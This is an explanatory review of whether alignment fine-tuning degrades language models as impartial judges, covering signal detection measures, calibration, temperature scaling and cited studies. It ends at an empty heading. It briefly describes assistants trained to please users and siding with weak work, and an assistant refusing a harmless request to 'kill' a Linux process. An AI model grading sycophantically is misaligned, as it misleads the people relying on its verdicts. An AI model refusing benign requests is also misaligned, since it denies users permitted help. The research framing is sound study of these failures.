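# Does alignment fine-tuning make language models worse at impartial evaluation?

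## The question and the training stages involved

Language models are programs that learn to predict text. Many organisations now also use them to grade answers, rate writing, check claims and rank other models on public leaderboards. A model used this way is called an LLM (large language model) judge. Most LLM judges are assistants, which means that after learning to predict text, they went through further training meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless. This training, called alignment fine-tuning, teaches a model how to treat the people it talks to. Whether it also makes the model a worse judge is an open question that is harder to test than it looks.

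Suppose a developer has two versions of one model judge 100 answers to history questions, 50 correct and 50 wrong. The base model, which has only learned to predict text, accepts 45 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones. The assistant that the developer built from it accepts 49 and 30. Accuracy falls from 80 to 69 percent, but on the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the statistical account of how observers tell a signal from noise, the two versions separate correct from wrong answers about equally well. The assistant is less accurate because it needs stronger evidence of an error before it rejects an answer, and a stricter instruction might undo the whole loss. If it had instead accepted 35 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, its accuracy would also have been 69 percent, but it would have become much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

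### What each stage of training supplies

Pretraining uses by far the most data. It adjusts the model's internal weights to raise the probability the model gives, at each position in a vast body of text, to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. The text is the only signal. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. The models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, and then on long documents. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning. A modern base model has therefore already trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, so comparing it with the finished assistant may understate the effect of such text.

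Post-training covers everything after pretraining and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on example conversations, and the loss excludes the user's part so that the model learns to produce replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the effect with a question about the capital of France. A base model might continue with more questions about capitals, while a fine-tuned one answers that it is Paris. SFT gives the model one reply to imitate per prompt, but no information about which other replies would have been worse.

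Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that comparison. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score r such that the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 percent. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The procedure does not record why raters preferred an answer, so if they favour answers that are accurate but also long, warm and confident in tone, the reward model learns to score all of these qualities highly.

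Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log[π(c)/π₀(c)] − β log[π(r)/π₀(r)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ the starting model, c the chosen answer, r the rejected one, and β a constant that governs how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The "preference" need not come from a person. For Olmo 3, as Lambert notes, the chosen answers came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Pairs like these convey the difference between a strong writer and a weak one, which overlaps with human approval without being the same thing.

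Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces opinion with a test. A program compares the model's answer with a known solution, or runs its code against unit tests, and typically returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. For example, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 earns the reward only if it answers 77. This signal comes closest to what a grader needs, but it is available only where a program can check the answer, and it rewards solving a problem, not grading someone else's solution.

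Refusal training uses SFT or RLHF rather than a separate algorithm. Developers include harmful requests in the training and treat declining as the right response because, as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) explains, training for helpfulness alone can make a model more compliant with such requests. The training signal depends on the kind of request, and a model may learn to refuse in response to the vocabulary of harmful requests as well as the harm itself.

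In practice, developers combine these methods. Olmo 3's reasoning version goes through SFT, DPO and training with checkable rewards, in that order, with a public checkpoint, or saved version, after each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces the conversational version to the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint rather than directly to the base model. Some developers now train separate specialist models and then use them all to teach a single final model. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3. For a model trained this way, it may be impossible to isolate the effect of RLHF. Alignment fine-tuning is also only part of post-training, so a gap between a base model and a finished assistant includes the effects of other training, such as training in mathematics.

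### How a language model delivers a verdict

An LLM can act as a judge with only a prompt that contains the grading instructions and the material to grade. The model continues the text, giving its verdict in the form the prompt specifies. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) asks for a score from 0 to 5, an accept-or-reject label and a rationale in one structured reply. Other prompts show two answers and ask for a choice. A well-known example from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models, tells the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, though a model may not obey. It also tells the judge to explain its comparison and then print A, B or, for a tie, C.

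Base models often fail to produce a verdict in the required format, so researchers who compare training stages tend to read the probabilities of the next token instead of generated text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) show a model two short stories, end the prompt with "The more creative response is Response", and record the probabilities of A and B. Suppose A receives 0.30 and B 0.10. Rescaled to add up to one, these give a 75 percent preference for A, or log-odds of about 1.1. They then reverse the order of the stories and average the two results, which cancels any constant bias towards one position. The size of the preference carries more information than the choice alone, because two models that answer A to every pair may still differ in how strongly they favour it, and so rank the pairs differently.

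In this example the remaining 0.60 of probability went to words that were neither A nor B, which suggests that the model may not be doing the task. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asks models whether a human or an AI wrote a text, and excludes from the statistical comparisons any condition in which the two permitted answers together receive less than 30 percent of the probability. Nik Khah and Bahreini accept a judge only if it prefers an intact story to the same words in random order in at least 80 percent of pairs. Neither check addresses the fact that reading the first token cuts off any reasoning the model would have written before answering. For a reasoning model, this method therefore captures a snap judgement that may differ from the verdict an ordinary user would get.

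### Four parts of impartial evaluation

Impartial evaluation means judging a case on its merits and ignoring features irrelevant to the question. No single accuracy figure captures this, so it is best to keep the measurable parts separate.

Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a judge's evidence separates two classes, such as flawed and sound answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that oversee other systems' recommendations, ties it to the gap between hits (rejecting an error) and false alarms (rejecting correct work). The criterion, written c, is how much evidence of a problem the judge requires before rejecting an answer. A harsh examiner and a lenient one can have equal sensitivity but very different criteria. The distinction matters in practice because a user can often correct a criterion by moving the cut-off, but moving it does not fix poor sensitivity.

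A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70 percent of the verdicts it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model which always reports 70 percent confidence, and is right 70 percent of the time, is perfectly calibrated. Yet its confidence is useless for deciding which verdicts to recheck. The common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, objects that ECE conflates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with a general tendency towards confidence or caution. Confidence can be read from token probabilities, a percentage stated in words or hedging in the reply,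 and a model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Indifference to irrelevant features is the part of impartial evaluation closest to the everyday meaning of impartiality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures it by taking the judgements a model got right, adding an irrelevant cue to the material, and counting the share that become wrong. If a judge gets 80 of 100 cases right and 12 of those flip, the rate is 15 percent. If the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, some would flip even without bias, so the rate needs to be compared with the rate when the same cases are repeated without the cue. Which features count as irrelevant also depends on the question. For example, length matters when judging whether a text is a good one-line summary, but not when judging whether a proof is valid.

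These measures can change together. A judge that favors longer answers becomes less sensitive to quality when length and quality are unrelated, and may seem more sensitive than it is on a test set where the better answers happen to be longer.

### Reasons to expect harm, and reasons to expect help

The main worry about preference training is that people may approve of answers that are not correct. Lambert describes the reward model as a proxy for what developers want, and warns that preference data can give too much weight to being supportive or confident relative to being accurate. A model trained this way may treat grading like any other conversation and try to please the writer of a weak essay.

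Post-training also tends to make a model's writing more uniform. Nik Khah and Bahreini argue that a judge whose taste had narrowed in the same way would give high marks to predictable writing, and a model that learned to write with more originality would not score any higher. The judge's scores might also fall in a narrow range, mostly sevens and eights.

Fine-tuning may also affect how a model judges sensitive material. Lambert reproduces an early case in which a user asks how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning to stop a running program, and the assistant refuses, treating the request as harmful. He attributes such failures to data guidelines and deployment settings as well as the training method. A model that rates threats or checks claims about poisons will often encounter similar vocabulary. If it refuses, the case gets no verdict, and a milder form of the same tendency could bias its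 verdicts towards "harmful".

Alignment fine-tuning might improve evaluation because a grading rubric is a set of instructions, and base models follow instructions poorly. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) argues that base models of the sizes it examines cannot carry out a rubric judgement. It therefore does not attribute the gap between base and instruction-tuned judges to post-training's effect on an existing ability, since the gap combines the creation of a judge with any knowledge of the field that training added. This makes it hard to measure an "alignment tax", a loss of capability caused by alignment fine-tuning, because the base model may not provide a usable baseline. There is some evidence that post-training can both help and harm judgement. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training on average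 weakened judgements of whether an AI had written a text, but fixed several models' poor judgements of negated statements.

### Where the change can lie

When a trained judge does worse than its base model, its internal states may no longer carry the information that separates good answers from bad. Alternatively, the model may still have this information but not use it. In that case a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations, can still recover the distinction, but the model's own answer does not reflect it. The fault is then in the readout, the process that turns represented information into an answer. A third possibility is that training has changed the model's response policy. The information still reaches the answer, but the model now accepts answers more readily, hedges, declines or sides with the user. The assistant that accepted 49 correct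 and 30 wrong answers fits this last description.

The remedy depends on what fine-tuning changed. If it changed the model's policy, a new cut-off or a reworded instruction may be enough. If the model still has the ability but doesn't use it, the readout can be adjusted with a little further training on labelled judgements, or the verdict can be taken from the probe instead. If the ability is gone, it is probably best to use another model.

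How often to expect outright loss of judgement depends partly on what post-training does, which is disputed. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format and style to use. If so, most damage to judgement should be a matter of readout or policy, and repairable. Lambert rejects the hypothesis as a general account. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone can raise a base model's scores across a range of reasoning tests, and the share of computing power used for post-training is growing quickly. Training on that scale could plausibly remove abilities as well as add them, so whether a recent model retains its base model's judgement needs to be tested case by case.

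Probes are the obvious tool for such a test, but their results need careful interpretation. A successful probe shows that the information is available in the model's activations, but it may be there only because it was plain in the text. Laubrock therefore compares the probes with classifiers that use only word and character sequences. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, since the model may encode the information in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

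## How to tell lost sensitivity from a moved threshold

When fine-tuning lowers a judge's accuracy, researchers can usually tell lost sensitivity from a moved threshold by counting the right and wrong verdicts for each class of answer. This method comes from signal detection theory. It can't distinguish the two in some cases, several of which occur with language models.

### Hits, false alarms and z

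When a judge labels answers "flawed" or "sound", its hit rate, H, is the share of flawed answers that it labels flawed. Its false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound answers that it labels flawed. The theory assumes that the judge's evidence of a flaw varies from answer to answer, following one bell curve for sound answers and another, further to the right, for flawed ones. The judge labels an answer flawed when the evidence exceeds its threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both H and F.

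To get from these rates to the curves, the theory uses a function called z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(.5) = 0. About 84.1 percent lies below a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(.841) = 1. In the same way z(.159) = −1 and z(.977) is about 2. Sensitivity and criterion are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

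c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means the judge leans against flagging answers, and a negative c means it leans towards flagging them. Papers differ in which class they treat as the signal, and swapping the classes reverses the sign of c but does not change d′.

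### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose that before fine-tuning, a judge flags 841 of 1,000 flawed answers and 159 of 1,000 sound ones. Here are two possible results of the training.

| | Starting judge | Stricter judge | Less sensitive judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | .841 | .977 | .739 |
| False-alarm rate, F | .159 | .500 | .261 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 74% | 74% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
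| c | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Both trained judges are right 74 percent of the time, but only one has lost sensitivity. The stricter judge catches nearly every flaw but also marks half of the good work as flawed. Its two curves are as far apart as before, so moving its threshold back up by one standard deviation would restore the original 84 percent accuracy. The less sensitive judge already has its threshold at the midpoint, which is the best place when the two classes are equally common, so no other threshold would raise its accuracy above 74 percent.

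Subtracting F from H without first converting both to z-scores would hide the difference between the two trained judges. H − F is .68 for the starting judge and .48 for both trained ones, so the stricter judge would appear to have lost as much sensitivity as the other.

The best threshold is at the midpoint only when flawed and sound answers are equally common. *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, a study of people judging whether a pattern tilted left or right, says accuracy is highest when c equals log(a)/d′, where a is the odds against the signal. If one answer in ten is flawed, a is 9, and a judge with a d′ of 2 should set c at about 1.1. It will miss more than half of the flaws but be right 93 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent at c = 0. A shift in c after fine-tuning is therefore not necessarily a fault, and may suit the cases the judge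 will meet in use better than the old setting did.

### The ROC curve

Each pair of H and F describes a judge at one threshold. Plotting H against F at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The starting judge and the stricter judge are two points on the same curve. The less sensitive judge is on a lower curve, closer to the diagonal where H equals F and the verdicts carry no information.

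The area under the curve (AUC) summarises this as the probability that the judge rates a random flawed answer as more likely to be flawed than a random sound one, with ties counting as half. Suppose the judge gives three flawed answers log-odds of 2.0, 0.5 and −0.3 in favour of "flawed", and gives two sound answers 0.8 and −1.0. Four of the six pairs of flawed and sound answers are in the right order, so the AUC is .67. Guessing gives .5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

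Drawing the curve requires graded output, such as a rating or the log-odds of the two answer words. Laubrock calculates sensitivity from the area under the curve (AUC), as d′ = √2 · z(AUC), so the calculation doesn't use the model's threshold. By this formula, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of .92, and a d′ of 1.3 to about .82. With only yes-or-no verdicts, a researcher has one point on the curve and must assume the shape of the rest.

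### Confidence: ECE and the Brier score

A judge's confidence ratings can perfectly separate its correct responses from its incorrect ones and still be badly overconfident. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who reports 100 percent confidence in every correct response and 99 percent in every incorrect one. The 99 percent is far too high because all of those responses are wrong.

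ECE measures this second failing. In the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made standard, it is

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where b runs over the confidence bins, n_b is the number of verdicts in a bin and n the total. Guo and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. A 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an older five-layer one, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence roughly matched its own.

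The Brier score is the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the probability the judge assigns to "flawed" for answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is flawed and 0 if sound. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always assigns 50 percent scores .25. Unlike ECE, the Brier score rewards a judge for distinguishing flawed answers from sound ones. As Cacioli notes, it splits into reliability (calibration), resolution (how far the true rate of flaws differs between confidence levels) and uncertainty (how mixed the cases are), but does not isolate the criterion. A worse Brier score after fine-tuning could reflect lost discrimination or distorted confidence.

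### What rescaling changes, and what it leaves alone

The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. For a judge with two possible answers and log-odds ℓ, the new probability is σ(ℓ/T), where σ is the logistic function. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50 percent.

Suppose a judge grades 400 answers and its log-odds for "flawed" take only four values, +4, +2, −2 and −4, with 100 answers at each. Of these, 88, 73, 27 and 12 respectively are actually flawed. The judge is right in 322 cases, or about 80 percent. But at +4 it gives a probability of 98 percent when 88 percent of the answers are flawed, and at +2 it gives 88 percent when 73 percent are flawed. Its ECE is .13 and its Brier score is .168. Dividing all the log-odds by 2 changes the probabilities to 88, 73, 27 and 12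 percent, which lowers the ECE to almost zero and the Brier score to .151. The AUC stays at .84 and every verdict stays the same, because the division changes neither the order of the log-odds nor their signs.

Calibration can also worsen without any loss of judgement. If fine-tuning only doubled a calibrated judge's log-odds, the judge's ECE would rise from almost zero to .13, but its ranking would stay the same. Worse calibration after training is therefore compatible with an intact ranking, and only the AUC or a similar measure can show whether the ranking got worse.

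Platt scaling, an older method that Guo and colleagues describe, replaces ℓ with aℓ + b and fits both constants to labelled cases. The slope a corrects the scale of the confidence, and the intercept b moves the threshold. As long as a is positive, the ranking of cases from most to least likely flawed stays the same. If two judges still differ in AUC after Platt scaling, they order the cases differently.

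Fitting even the single constant T requires a calibration set on which the model makes some errors. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the model makes none, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes it completely certain of every answer. Fitting T on a small set of easy cases could therefore produce the overconfidence it was meant to correct.

Evidence suggests that correcting confidence this way does little for ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested three image classifiers that could decline to answer when unsure. Temperature scaling consistently reduced ECE but barely changed how close the classifiers came to an ideal ranking of cases by how likely each answer was to be right. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking most. These were not language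 models, but the arithmetic is the same for two-answer verdicts.

The guarantee can fail in several ways, such as when the judge has more than two possible answers (A, B and tie, for example). Changing the temperature still leaves each case's top answer the same, but it can change which of two cases has the more confident verdict. Rabanser and Papernot give a pair of cases with raw scores, or logits, of (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). The top answers have probabilities of .58 and .51 at T = 1, but .41 and .43 at T = 3, which reverses their order. In the first case, the other two answers are equally likely and both gain probability at the higher temperature, while in the second, one is nearly as likely as the top answer and the other is very unlikely. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) has a four-answer example in which the order changes at both a lower and a higher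 temperature.

Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare, but drastic rescaling can cause enough of them to matter. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), dividing the logits by about 15 reduced how well confidence separated right from wrong classifications, with AUC falling from .841 to .789. That temperature is far higher than the 2 in the example above, so modest rescaling seems nearly harmless to the ranking, though it may not always be.

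The guarantee also requires the same temperature for every case. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes selective scaling, in which a small network estimates whether each prediction is right and assigns it one of two temperatures. A case with log-odds of 3 and a temperature of 3 would then rank below a case with log-odds of 2 and a temperature of 1. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect if it made a model's answers more emphatic on some topics than on others, and no single temperature would undo that.

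Rounding also erases the order of cases whose different scores become tied, which happens when the judge reports whole-number scores or the software stores its logits at low precision. Unlike rescaling stored probabilities, raising the temperature at which a model writes its answers can change the answer itself. In Cacioli's experiments with Llama 3 and Mistral, raising the temperature changed both sensitivity and criterion.

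### Sensitivity below chance

A d′ below zero, or an AUC below .5, means that the judge tends to rate sound answers as more flawed than the flawed ones. For example, after post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper texts in Laubrock's authorship task, so it rated the human text as more AI-like in about three of every four pairs.

A general bias towards one verdict cannot lower AUC, because it adds the same amount to the log-odds of every case. If a flawed answer has log-odds of 1 of being flagged and a sound one has 0, adding 5 gives 6 and 5. The flawed answer still ranks higher, so AUC is unchanged, even though the judge now flags both and its accuracy on a balanced set may fall to 50 percent.

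To score below chance, a judge must respond to a feature associated with the classes but treat it as evidence for the wrong class. Suppose the flawed answers in a test set are long and polished and the sound ones are terse. A judge that takes polish as a sign of quality will rank the flawed answers higher. This is also a bias in the everyday sense, but it depends on the content of each case, so moving the threshold doesn't correct it. Reversing the verdicts would help on that test set but hurt on one where the polished answers are sound. A negative sensitivity estimate from a small sample may also be due to chance, so it needs a confidence interval that excludes zero.

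### Where the method breaks down

The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which is often untrue of human data. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* reports that evidence in detection tasks tends to vary more when the target is present than when it is absent. Suppose evidence for sound answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and evidence for flawed answers has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. With a threshold at 0, H is .841 and F is .5, so d′ is 1. With a threshold at 2, H is .5 and F is .023, so d′ doubles to 2 even though the evidence is the same. A threshold at −3 gives a d′ of −0.5, while the AUC is .81 throughout. The rule that bias cannot push sensitivity below chance therefore holds strictly for the AUC, but not for a d′ calculated from one pair of rates.

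Plotting z(H) against z(F) at several thresholds reveals the problem. Equal widths give a line with a slope of 1. When Cacioli scored models' answers to factual questions by the probability the models gave them, the slope was .78 for the base version of Llama 3 and .63 for the instruction-tuned version. A comparison of those two models by plain d′ could therefore mistake a change in threshold for a change in sensitivity. The standard correction is

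d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s · z(F)]

where s is the slope. In the example above s is .5, and d_a is 1.26 at every threshold. The AUC is a simpler way out when graded scores are available, since it makes no assumption about the shape of the curves.

A different problem arises when a judge flags every flawed answer, because H is then 1 and z(H) is infinite. Researchers usually apply a log-linear correction, which adds half a case to the count of flagged answers and one case to the total. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* does this for observers with no false alarms. With the correction, 50 out of 50 gives a z of 2.3 and 500 out of 500 gives 3.1, so the result partly depends on the size of the test. Laubrock's calculation from the AUC has a similar limit, which is 3.64 for 100 pairs of statements and 4.54 for 748. Two judges at the limit may differ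 a good deal and still get the same score. Cacioli ran into this problem on a four-option test where one model got 97.5 percent right, and recommends harder questions that bring accuracy down to between 70 and 85 percent.

Small tests give imprecise estimates of d′ even when scores are not near the ceiling. With 50 flawed and 50 sound answers, the standard error of a d′ of 2 is about 0.3. The fall from 2.0 to 1.3 in the worked example would be less than twice the standard error of the difference between two independent samples. With 1,000 answers of each kind, the same fall would be clearly larger than sampling error.

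Some judges give almost every case the same answer. If a judge flags all 50 flawed answers and 49 of 50 sound ones, its corrected d′ is 0.44. Changing one verdict, so that it flags only 48 of the sound ones, raises d′ to 0.68. Such near-uniform answers are common with language models. In 23 of 36 conditions in Laubrock's study, the model gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts. The log-odds still varied, so they could be used to rank the texts and compute an AUC. But that AUC describes what a user could get by choosing a better cut-off, which requires the token probabilities. Someone who sees only the printed verdicts learns almost nothing from such a judge, however well it ranks the texts.

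Finally, instructions meant to move only the threshold often move sensitivity as well. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative. Some prompts warned that one of the answers carried a high risk. GPT-5's criterion moved away from the risky answer in every task, as it should. However, when the task was to spot a missing "the", its d′ also differed by 41 percent between the prompt with no warning and one of the prompts with a warning. Most of the other changes in d′ were small or uncertain. Cacioli's prompt asking for caution barely moved the criterion, lowered sensitivity by between 0.11 and 0.25, and led the two instruction-tuned models to refuse about one question in ten.

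Laubrock changed the stated share of AI-written texts from 20 to 80 percent. The threshold moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, and in the other 24 it was stuck because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. Sensitivity, which should have stayed constant, changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. A difference of that size between a base model and its fine-tuned version is weak evidence of lost sensitivity unless it appears with several wordings of the prompt.

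## Overconfidence and bunched scores after training

Assistants tend to put more of their probability on a single answer than their base models do. As a result, an assistant used as a judge is too confident in its verdicts, and its numerical scores cluster on a few values.

### Why rewards concentrate probability

Suppose that, in cases a model cannot tell apart, answer A is right 70 percent of the time and answer B 30 percent. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next, and on average this penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70 percent. Reinforcement learning rewards only the answer given. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that answers A with probability p earns 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) on average. This average is highest when p is 1, so any probability the model keeps on B lowers its expected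 reward.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this effect. With the penalty included, the best probabilities are

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model, r(y) the expected reward of answer y, and β the strength of the penalty. With two possible answers, training adds the difference in their expected rewards, divided by β, to the starting log-odds. If β is .2, a calibrated 55 percent becomes 67, 70 becomes 95 and 90 becomes 99.8. The model is now overconfident, but its cases are still in the same order. Dividing the new log-odds by 3 gives 56, 72 and 89 percent, so a single temperature almost undoes the change.

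That repair depends on the reward tracking correctness. If raters also like firm answers on some topics, no single temperature can undo the change.

Supervised fine-tuning can concentrate probability too. It uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, but shows the model only one reply per prompt, often several times. The model can then lower its loss by giving almost all its probability to the replies it has seen.

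### Early evidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mainly studied base models of up to 52 billion parameters, and found the largest well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. In a brief side experiment, models that had also gone through RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. The same temperature worked for all three, which suggests that RLHF had sharpened the probabilities fairly evenly. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no temperature could correct.

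OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed a similar change in a commercial model. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, while the post-trained model was significantly worse calibrated. Yet the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI gave them. A distorted confidence scale would produce this pattern, although the report's calibration plots cannot show whether the ranking of answers also suffered.

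Developers have published little about calibration since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who can usually compare a base model with its assistant version only when both are openly available.

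Besides using token probabilities, researchers can measure a judge's confidence by asking for it. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked five assistants to state the probability that their answers were right. They compared these stated probabilities with a substitute for token probabilities, the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. On trivia questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was .078 using agreement between samples and .024 using stated probabilities. On science questions, asking for one guess and its probability lowered ECE only from .219 to .201, but asking for four guesses, each with a probability, lowered it to .056.

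Stated confidence was not always better at picking out the right answers. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model would be if it answered only the questions it was most confident about, averaged over different cut-offs. For the largest Llama 2 chat model, stating a probability improved ECE on the trivia questions from .151 to .071 but worsened this second measure from .865 to .793. The stated confidence matched the model's accuracy more closely on average but was less useful for deciding which answers to recheck.

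Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, examined which stage of training worsens calibration. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on example conversations and then applied RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the calibration error, which generally grew with each pass through the data. The error was greater with Alpaca, a set of replies generated by a GPT model, than with more varied conversations written by volunteers. RLHF added no significant further error.

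This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. The RLHF run started from a model that fine-tuning on Alpaca had already made overconfident, and it used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the same study, LoRA prevented most of the harm from supervised fine-tuning, so an RLHF run that updated every weight might have done more damage.

### Six models before and after training

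Most studies test assistants in a chat format and base models in plain text, so a difference between them could come from the format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of training from that of format. They gave MMLU questions to six base models in plain text, and to the trained versions both in plain text and with the chat template, which marks the turns of a conversation.

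| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, trained | ECE, trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | .066 | .118 | .167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | .057 | .080 | .109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | .043 | .240 | .242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | .040 | .113 | .137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | .062 | .384 | .421 |
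| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | .103 | .223 | .245 |

On average, training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points, from about .06 to .19. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated, but the size of the change varied widely. ECE almost doubled for the larger Llama model and rose nearly sevenfold for the smaller Gemma model. The trained versions had been through all of post-training, so these results can't show whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning caused the changes.

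Training also worsened the Brier score, by 6.5 points, even though accuracy rose. Overconfidence alone could explain this.

In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models each of the four options in turn and asked how likely it was to be correct. They measured confidence as the probability of the word "true", as a stated percentage, and as a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The trained versions had a higher ECE than the base versions on all three measures. With the chat template, stated percentages had an ECE between .41 and .71, well above each model's figure in the table.

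Tian and colleagues found that asking for a probability often helps, which seems to contradict this result. But they asked models about their own best guesses, whereas three of every four answers in the newer test were wrong. A model that reported 80 percent confidence in every option there would have an ECE of .55, because only 25 percent of the options were correct. The newer test is closer to judging, since a judge must often assess answers that it would not have given itself.

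The trained models were also more confident in answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. On MMLU, average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 percentage points on the "true" measure, 18 on stated percentages and 27 on verbal phrases. The difference also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions. GPT-5.2 showed it too, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

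The extra confidence was most noticeable for some wrong answers, which got almost no confidence when they came from the user but up to 60 percent when they appeared as the model's own. Raising confidence mainly in wrong answers would narrow the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, so this may be more than a change of scale. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the answer into the user's turn before asking for a confidence rating, which requires no retraining. A judge that grades other models' work usually receives that work in the user's turn already, so the problem mainly affects a model asked to check what it has just written.

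### When concentration damages the ranking

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, asked the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B each question 12 times and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones less well for the chat model, a loss that rescaling would not obviously repair. On trivia questions, the AUC was .875 for the base model and .792 for the chat model. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, it was .778 for the base model and .681 for the chat model.

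Concentrated probability could explain this. If a model repeats one answer 12 times both when it is right and when it is wrong, neither case shows any variation, so variation cannot distinguish them. Rewording the questions restored part of the difference. When Cox and colleagues drew two answers to each of six paraphrases, the chat model's AUC rose to .836 on the trivia questions, while the base model's hardly changed, at .881. The chat model's answers could therefore still provide some information about likely errors that repeating a single prompt did not reveal. This result may not generalise, because the comparison covers only one pair of fairly old models and each model's AUC depends on its own set of errors.

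### Reward models that favour confident answers

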